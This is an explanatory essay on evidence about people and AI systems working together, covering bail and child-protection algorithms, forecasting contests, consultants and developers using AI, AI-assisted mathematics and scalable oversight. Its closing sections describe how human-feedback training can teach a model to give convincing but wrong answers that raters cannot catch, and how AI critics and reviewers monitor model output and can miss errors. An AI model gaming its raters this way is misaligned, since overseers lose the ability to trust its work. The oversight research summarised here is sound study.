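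In the mid-Atlantic city, judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 (15.9%) missed court or were arrested again. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the number would have been about 15 if the court had released all 100. On that rough estimate, detaining 17 people prevented misconduct by one or two. Some voters would accept that and others would find it outrageous. Better predictions can reduce both needless detentions and misconduct after release, but they can't determine how many people a city should jail to prevent one missed court date.

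Child protection involves a similar choice. A child may die if no one investigates, but an investigation can traumatize a family that has done nothing wrong.

When a formula gives recommendations, someone has already answered this question by choosing the cut-off. The public can at least debate that choice, which it usually can't do with a judge's private cut-off.

### Whether people are owed a human judgment

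Another objection to automation would apply even if the algorithm were much more accurate than any judge. A score treats a defendant as one of many people with similar records. But before the state jails someone for something they have not yet done, it arguably owes them a decision by a person who considers their individual case, listens to their explanation and can be made to answer for the result. Imai (2025), one of the researchers behind the Dane County trial, writes in slides for a talk on the trial that we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable" even when human decisions are worse.

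This is a serious reason to keep a judge, but Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions in the city they studied, at the same release rates, would prevent about 300 offences a year (including missed court dates). Anyone who defends the judge's role on grounds of legitimacy should be willing to say that keeping the judge is worth that many additional offences.

The best reply is that inconsistent human judgment is unfair too. In the same city, some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, and a defendant's judge depended on the time of the arrest. Two people with the same record and charge could therefore face very different chances of release. A judge who has just heard about somebody else's violent crime may also be harsher. This hardly seems to respect defendants as individuals. An algorithm would at least treat defendants with identical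 records the same way.

A consistent formula can still be unfair, though, since it can make the same unfair distinction every time. Grimon and Mills estimate that using their algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income families than the social workers did, without protecting those children better. But social workers without the score investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and access to the score nearly removed the gap. The study included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. In bail decisions, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

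Having a judge doesn't guarantee the kind of judgment that the legitimacy argument calls for, either. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants appear by video from jail, usually for less than five minutes, before a judge who has generally decided already and typically asks no questions. Public accountability doesn't necessarily help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct barely changed, and the judges' decisions soon returned to normal.

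The legitimacy argument therefore supports a proper hearing, but gives little support to having a judge merely sign off on a file. The argument is much stronger for detention than for release, because a defendant whom an algorithm releases loses nothing by not seeing a judge. A court could let the algorithm release people with low scores and spend the time saved on longer hearings for those it might detain. Victims might object to some of those releases, and no study here has tested such a system.

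## Forecasting world events

Forecasting mostly avoids the missing outcomes that make bail decisions hard to study. If the question is whether a president will leave office before July, everyone knows the answer by July, whatever anyone predicted. The answer also can't be in an AI system's training data, because it doesn't exist when the forecast is made. Each forecast is a probability, so a person and an AI system can form a team without communicating if someone averages their forecasts.

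### How an average can beat both forecasters

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

$$(f - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe.

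Suppose a human and an AI each forecast two events, and both events happen:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 90% | 50% | 0.13 |
| AI | 50% | 90% | 0.13 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 70% | 0.09 |

Each forecaster could predict one event well but not the other. The average of their forecasts scores better than either because squaring the errors penalizes one large miss more than two medium ones.

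*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the general rule, dating from the 1990s, that the error of an average forecast equals the average error of the individual forecasts minus a term for how much they disagree. In the example, each forecast is 20 percentage points from the average, so the disagreement term is 0.2² = 0.04 and the error of the average is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09.

The rule doesn't guarantee that the average beats the better member. If the AI says 90% for both events and the human says 50% for both, they disagree as much as before and the average still scores 0.09, but the AI alone scores 0.01. A simple average of two forecasters beats the better one only if the disagreement term is more than half the gap between their scores. Giving the better forecaster more weight helps, but choosing the weight well requires a record of both forecasting the same questions.

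### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The US government has tried to build such teams. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether machines could improve on crowds of human forecasters. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes one entry, SAGE, and its results on 398 questions between April and November 2019. One question was what gasoline would cost in Nairobi that November.

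SAGE's machine forecasts came mainly from simple statistical models that extended a series of past figures, such as prices or interest rates. About 45% of the questions had a suitable series. The 547 human participants were online workers who earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. Some saw only past data and news, some also saw a model's forecast, and others could adjust the model. A separate control group of 538 people had neither charts nor machine forecasts.

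The system then pooled the human and machine forecasts, dropping older ones and giving more weight to people with good records. A machine forecast counted as much as the forecasts of eight average people on questions with a data series, and four on other questions.

On a version of the Brier scale that runs from 0 to 2, SAGE's best method scored 0.3065 and the best control method 0.3398, an improvement of about 10%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about 97% of this improvement would have remained without machine forecasts in the pool. Much of it came from a better formula for pooling human forecasts and from having more of them, since SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts.

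Machine forecasts may have helped indirectly, because many participants had seen them. On questions that the strongest model covered, pooled forecasts from people who could see machine forecasts were 6% more accurate. Adding the model's forecasts to the pool improved accuracy by another 2–3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own. Only the more skilled forecasters seemed to benefit from seeing the machine forecasts.

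On 153 questions, the best models did better than the average person and slightly worse than the best pool of people who hadn't seen the models' forecasts. There is some sign that people and models complement each other, because they did well on different questions. Averaging their forecasts should therefore help. The clearer advantage was in saving labour. When the researchers deleted some of the human forecasts, accuracy fell less if the pool included a model, so a hybrid system could cover more questions with the same number of people.

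### Forecasting with a chatbot

Language models made a different kind of team possible because forecasters could discuss the question with them. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six quantities, including the dollar–ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. Some had a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to reason like a superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Others had the same model instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before.

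Errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the bad one than in the control group. This is odd, because the bad assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When the researchers asked it directly about the migrants, its answer was nearly six times the true number.

Part of the result comes from one question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, which many people seem to have confused with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, errors fell by 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one. It is more believable that the good assistant would help more, but the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data. The badly instructed assistant still helped, perhaps because discussing a question with any capable model makes people think harder about it.

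The study can't show complementarity because it didn't score the AI alone against the teams. It doesn't quite establish augmentation either, because even the control group had a chatbot, though a weaker one that was told not to forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues compared their result to chess and expected the human contribution to disappear if AI became much better at forecasting.

### AI catches up with the professionals

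AI has since become much better at forecasting. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI system had won it before.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The bots' score relative to the professionals has changed quickly, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

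| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot. The quality of the bots mattered more than their number. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the harm from adding weak forecasters to the average far outweighed the benefit of their variety.

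Other evidence agrees. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably drawn level on the institute's own benchmark. The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his earlier view that language models couldn't compete with the best people. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

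### Does a person still improve the forecast?

No published test seems to have combined professional forecasters with a leading 2026 AI system and compared the result with that system alone. An August 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, reports little on human-AI forecasting beyond the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues and a preliminary pilot. Three kinds of evidence come close to such a test.

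The nearest direct test is a reanalysis of older data. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied a simple rule. A person and a machine each answer yes or no, their answer stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. If a person is right with probability $p_H$ and the machine with probability $p_M$, and their mistakes are independent, the rule is right with probability

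$$p_H p_M + p_H^2(1-p_M) + p_H p_M(1-p_H)$$

With people at 70% and the machine at 75%, this gives 80.5%, better than either alone. If the machine is at 85% instead, the result is 84.7%, just below the machine alone.

Real mistakes are rarely independent. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to 52 questions from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition and 422 from ForecastBench. It was more accurate than a majority vote of three people, by about 10 percentage points on the first set and about 4 on the second, but the machine alone was more accurate still. The people were online recruits, the language model dated from 2024, and converting probabilities to yes-or-no answers discarded information. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a professional could add today.

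*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found a similar result for business forecasts. People and models predicted which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The best model ordered about 79% of pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best person, and no combination of people and AI beat that model.

The most encouraging evidence comes from studies that use prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability, although some of the money now comes from AI systems. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, and *ForecastGym* (2026) tested four language models.

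| Questions | AI without market price | Market price | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench markets | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| *ForecastGym* | 0.222 | 0.199 | 0.200 |

In the first row, a weighted average that gave the AI about a third of the weight was more accurate than either of its components. In the second, the AI took the price into account in its own forecast. Averaging the price in again made the result slightly worse, at 0.079, presumably because the AI had already used the information in the price.

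In *ForecastGym*, even the best blend of the models and the market scored slightly worse than the market alone. The averaging rule explains why. An equal blend gained about 0.007 from the disagreement between the models and the market, but lost about 0.012, half the gap between their scores, because the models were less accurate.

By the same rule, the professionals and bots that tied in summer 2026 were good candidates for a team. If two forecasters have the same Brier score but disagree on any question, the average of their forecasts will score better than either one. Averaging the two Metaculus teams' forecasts would therefore probably have beaten both, though perhaps by very little, and this would be easy to check.

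That opportunity may not last, because if the AI keeps improving, the gap in skill will outweigh the benefit of disagreement. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) raises the concern that people who consult the same AI may also start to make the same mistakes, although Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent loss of accuracy in the crowd. Repeated attempts by the same AI can also supply different opinions. Alur and colleagues improved their system's score from 0.118 to 0.114 just by averaging ten of its own attempts, which costs far less than hiring a professional.

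### What is left for people

People still have to decide which questions are worth asking. Alur and colleagues complain that forecasting benchmarks include questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings, which matter to few governments or firms. A useful question must also be precise enough to have a clear answer. A manufacturer may want to know whether the supply of chips will get worse, but a forecaster needs a question that specifies a quantity, a source and a date. An AI system can help with the wording, though it can't know what the manufacturer is worried about unless someone explains.

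People can also supply facts that aren't public. AI forecasters depend heavily on current information. On 64 questions about live events, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 when it could search for news and 0.361 when it couldn't (lower is better). The second score is worse than answering 50% every time. A buyer who has heard that a supplier is about to miss a delivery may therefore greatly improve the AI's forecast by telling it. The buyer may be wise to share the fact but not their own estimate, because GPT-4 readily repeated clinicians' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues. None of these forecasting studies tested giving the AI private information in this way.

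Finally, a decision requires more than a probability. Suppose a shipping company can avoid a strait for $1 million, and a closure would otherwise cost it $5 million. Avoiding the strait saves money on average if the chance of closure is above 20%, so a good forecast nearly determines the choice. A government deciding whether to evacuate its citizens from a country has no such figures to compare, and someone has to be accountable for the decision.

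A government deciding whether to evacuate would also want to know what would happen if it did and if it didn't. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists these conditional forecasts among the open problems for AI. They are hard to score for the same reason as bail decisions, because a government that evacuates never finds out what would have happened if it had stayed.

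## Consulting, software and mathematics

A forecaster produces one number, whereas a consultant or a programmer does many kinds of task in a week. An AI system can be much better than the person at one task and much worse at another, so the person also has to know when to rely on it.

### GPT-4 and the consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, tested this in 2023 on 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Senior people at the firm helped design two sets of realistic tasks of similar complexity, and each consultant did one set.

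In the first set, 385 consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 tasks, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of work. The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most room to grow, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the right answer. The researchers adjusted this case until GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and files.

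Within each set, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Graders scored quality and coherence from 1 to 10.

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
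| Brand: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand: coherence of the argument | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 improved quality by about a third, and consultants who had done worse on an earlier test without AI gained the most. On the brand case, consultants using GPT-4 worked faster but were wrong more often. The group given a short course in prompting did worst, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The course may have made people more willing to use the model without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

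The shoe tasks show that consultants did better with GPT-4 than without it, but the experiment had no AI-only arm, so GPT-4 alone might have done as well as the consultants who used it. The brand case is clearer because the experiment's designers had picked a problem that GPT-4 failed. Consultants who used GPT-4 almost certainly beat GPT-4 alone there, but they did worse than consultants working without it. In most of the diagnosis trials, by contrast, doctors who used AI beat unaided doctors but lost to the AI alone.

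The harm came from a single case that the designers chose because the model would fail on it. The result shows that AI can make skilled people worse at familiar work, but it does not show how often this happens in a normal week of consulting.

### Why they couldn't see the boundary

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the limit of what AI can do a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A language model that can do a hard task may fail at an easier one, so people can't judge it the way they usually judge a colleague. In 2023, some models were good at generating ideas but made mistakes in basic arithmetic.

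GPT-4 also helped with so much of a consultant's job that each good answer gave people a reason to trust the next one. Its developers gave no guidance on where it would fail, so people had to learn by trial and error. But people can only learn from errors they notice, and the wrong answers on the brand case were well written. Like a client, the graders didn't know which brand was right. They scored wrong recommendations made with GPT-4's help around 7 for coherence, while correct recommendations from consultants without AI averaged about 6.

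The boundary has moved a long way since then. The study appeared in a journal in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard (2026), when the version of GPT-4 it tested was almost three years old. A leading model would probably now solve the brand case, though nobody seems to have rerun the experiment. The list of tasks that GPT-4 could and couldn't do is therefore of little use today. The more lasting finding is that experts couldn't see where the boundary lay in their own field. A moving boundary is also harder to learn. For example, a consultant who learned in 2023 not to trust AI with a spreadsheet may now be turning down good help.

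### One person with AI against two without

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble tested whether AI could stand in for a human colleague. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that 791 professionals worked on real product problems, either individually or in pairs, and with or without AI. Some were engineers and scientists and others worked in marketing, according to Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*.

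Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. The working-paper version also found that AI narrowed the differences between professions. Without AI, research staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones, but people with AI proposed a mix of both whatever their background. This suggests that AI supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from another department would have brought.

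That is good evidence of augmentation, but again there was no AI-only arm. The gains at Procter & Gamble and on the shoe tasks fit Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that teams do better at creating things than at making decisions.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Professionals can misjudge how much AI helps them, even in work they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks from these projects, they randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

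The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. A firm that decides whether AI is working by asking its staff could therefore be badly misled.

A trial at Google the year before had found the opposite effect on speed. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval (*How much does AI impact development speed?*). A plausible reason for the difference is that METR's developers were working on their own projects, which they knew far better than any model did, so they had less to gain from help and may have lost time explaining the background. But the trials also used different tools and people, so it's hard to be sure.

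METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. Those are probably the tasks on which AI saves the most time, so the experiment may have underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how long each task had taken.

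That last problem reflects a change in the job. A developer running three agents at once is assigning work and deciding what to do with the results, rather than getting help with typing code.

### Who steers the software

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published by OpenAI, measures how often agents at the company finish research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

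The boundary is still jagged, as OpenAI acknowledges in its title. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both are routine jobs at an AI company, and an outsider would struggle to guess that agents were about three times as likely to succeed at the first.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, also states that AI had automated some parts of the company's AI research while people stayed involved, and that the research had not sped up significantly overall. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

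The 88% figure measures how often people took part, not how much they added. A change in which someone typed one sentence of instructions counts the same as one in which someone rewrote half the code. The figure also doesn't show whether the code would have been worse without their involvement.

AI could write most of the code for a research project without speeding it up much. Suppose writing code takes half the project's time, and people spend the other half choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before, a speedup of only 1.8 times. The work people do would then take up about 90% of the project's time, so making the AI even faster would hardly help.

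Evidence from Anthropic suggests that people are not holding the work back much. METR's staff examined the company from the inside for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

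Google's position has also become less clear. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is in tension with the October finding of no significant acceleration, but it is compatible with the 88% figure, since AI can do a lot of useful work on a change that a person still has to steer.

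Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, writes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that people have to steer models because the models have trouble working out what the user wants, respecting unwritten limits, and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change. Its benchmark tries to measure this by testing whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, which is a higher standard than whether it runs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. A solution earns partial credit for each requirement it meets and nothing if it fails an essential one, so the score is not the share of tasks solved.

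These weaknesses come partly from missing information. A maintainer may know that the team plans to replace a component next year, or that an important customer depends on an odd feature. For now, programmers can contribute this knowledge as well as code. A model could use it if somebody wrote it down, so people may lose this part of the job as firms document more.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and the single prompt

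In mathematics, it is easier to see who did what, because a computer can check a proof if someone writes out every step in a language such as Lean. This process, called formalization, takes a lot of work because proofs written for people skip many steps that readers can fill in themselves.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy

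$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and the agents followed a simplified version of it. Their proof runs to 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that a small team started the run and that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, provided the mathematical guidance by occasionally telling the agents which part to finish soon. The agents wrote the intermediate statements. Before working on one, they usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false statements early.

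People contributed much more before the run than during it. They had supplied Wiles's argument, a large library of formal mathematics called Mathlib, and part of an earlier attempt at the same formalization. They also changed how the agents worked together. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, the effort succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which, so an agent can see what needs proving next.

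Kasparov similarly argued that the two amateurs who won the freestyle chess tournament had a good procedure that made up for their weak chess. In the Fermat project, a better procedure seems to have mattered more than Peng's hints, but this isn't certain because nobody ran the new platform without the hints.

Two months later, OpenAI released a set of results that had required even less human guidance. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

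| | Fermat's Last Theorem | OpenAI's 372 problems |
|---|---|---|
| What was new | A computer-checked version of a known proof | New mathematics |
| Who chose the problem | People | People |
| Guidance during the work | Occasional instructions on priorities | Mostly none after the first prompt |
| Who found the proof | Wiles and others, with the missing steps filled in by AI | AI |

New mathematics needed less guidance than a theorem proved in 1995, probably because the job was smaller. An answer to an open problem can fit in one manuscript, whereas the Fermat agents had to keep tens of thousands of theorems consistent with one another. OpenAI's model also made progress on only about 9% of its problems, and OpenAI could drop the rest. Peng's team had one theorem to prove, so the whole project would have failed if they had given up on a difficult part.

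### Answers, or problems and standards

In these two mathematical projects, people chose the problems and decided what would count as a solution, but they contributed almost none of the new answers. Even in the Fermat project, the agents chose some of the problems themselves, using the map of theorems to decide what to attempt next.

Setting the standard is a large job because a correct answer may still not be good enough. Lean verified the Fermat proof, but most of the code is not yet in a form that Mathlib's maintainers would accept, because they want proofs that others can read and reuse. Cognition makes the same distinction in software by asking whether a maintainer would accept code that works.

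People also disagree about what an answer is worth. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the formalization. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true. But Buzzard also called the formalization an extraordinary achievement, because the same methods could find errors in other published work. A proof checker can't judge an answer's worth, because that depends on what mathematicians want to know.

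AI has not taken over as much of the work in software. In October, people at OpenAI still had to help with or take over more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so they were contributing answers as well as choosing problems. In consulting, the best experiment is still the one with GPT-4, which can't show how consultants and AI divide the work today. A consultant's answer is also harder to check than a proof, because the client may learn only years later whether the recommended brand grew.

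Companies often say that choosing which problems to work on remains a human job. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. This describes who has the authority to decide, but it isn't evidence that people decide better than an AI system would. None of the studies here compared research directions chosen by people with those chosen by AI.

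Such a comparison would need a measure of what makes a problem worth solving. A company might use revenue or the performance of its next model, and an AI system could plausibly learn to choose problems well by either measure. But a mathematician may want to understand why a theorem is true, which a machine's 13 million correct lines may not explain.

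## Checking the answers of AI systems

A proof checker can verify that a mathematical argument is valid, but most of what AI systems write has no such test, so people have to judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the model may learn to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

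People already have trouble checking the answers of AI systems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that typical people could no longer consistently judge language models' output without help. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems will soon write more code than people can review thoroughly. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight or amplified oversight. One proposed remedy is a human-AI team that judges another AI system's work.

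### Supervising a model that knows more

It is hard to test whether people can supervise a system that knows more than they do, because somebody has to know the right answers. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task without expert help, and the experts then grade the results.

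Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using answer keys instead of the experts. Participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they could look at for only five minutes. They could question a chatbot that was often wrong.

| | People alone | Chatbot alone | People with chatbot | Experts (estimated) |
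|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Story questions | 49% | 67% | 77% | 94% |

The teams did much better than either the person or the chatbot alone, mostly because participants questioned the chatbot closely. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, tested each option in a separate, new conversation, and requested quotations they could look up in the story. They learned to trust the chatbot's facts but not its arithmetic.

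The experiment was very small, with four people on each task. The researchers had dropped a fifth person from each group for doing better alone than the chatbot did. This was reasonable because sandwiching needs non-experts, but it also removed the people the chatbot was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real supervisors can't do. That probably mattered little, since their scores barely rose from the first half to the second. A more worrying result is that 19% of the group's combined answers were wrong on the 84 exam questions where those answers were as confident as the scale allowed.

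The design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who direct a model to write software they can't check themselves.

### Models that criticise code

In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers a list of possible errors instead of a chatbot. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to find mistakes in programs written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the programs and describe the bugs. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, which was easier because they knew what a good critique had to mention. Training rewarded CriticGPT for writing critiques like those they ranked highly.

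CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. They came from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers for training, though they weren't the best programmers available.

In each human-AI team, a contractor edited a critique written by CriticGPT. Contractors often kept or deleted its comments and less often added their own. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, the teams' critiques were about as complete as those from CriticGPT alone and much more complete than those from contractors alone. The teams raised fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than contractors alone.

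So there was no complementarity on completeness alone. But a critic can always look more thorough by listing more suspected bugs, which also produces more false alarms. When the researchers varied how many problems CriticGPT listed, no setting matched the team's balance of completeness and false alarms. The contractors improved the result mainly by removing bad comments.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is uneven, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, but it suggests that a critic can help choose which answers to recheck. The researchers did not test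 whether a model trained on the better ratings would write better code, because that would have cost too much.

OpenAI later put AI code review into everyday use. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reported that an AI reviewer checked every proposed change to the company's internal code and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive. Those reactions don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much. The reviewer is also part of the same model that writes the code, so it may miss the mistakes that the model tends to make. More elaborate methods still seem to be experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

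### Splitting the work by confidence

In both of those experiments, people worked on every item. Google DeepMind tested whether giving people only the items the AI is unsure about works better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models and asked whether each was accurate. They used labels from high-quality human raters as the ground truth.

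The AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, then took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict as its confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Online workers who did their own research judged 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% if several people voted on each sentence. AI help made people more accurate, but still no more accurate than the AI alone when they rated every sentence.

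Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences. On those, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's answers there raised accuracy over the whole set by

$$\frac{280 \times (0.713 - 0.605)}{1918} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The team beat both its members even though people rated only 15% of the sentences.

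The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to test it on. A range of other thresholds also gave better results than the AI, so the benefit is probably real, but it may be smaller on new sentences.

### Evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. The AI was less accurate than people on these sentences, but its searches might still have turned up useful information. The researchers showed different groups different parts of the AI's work. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

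| What the raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

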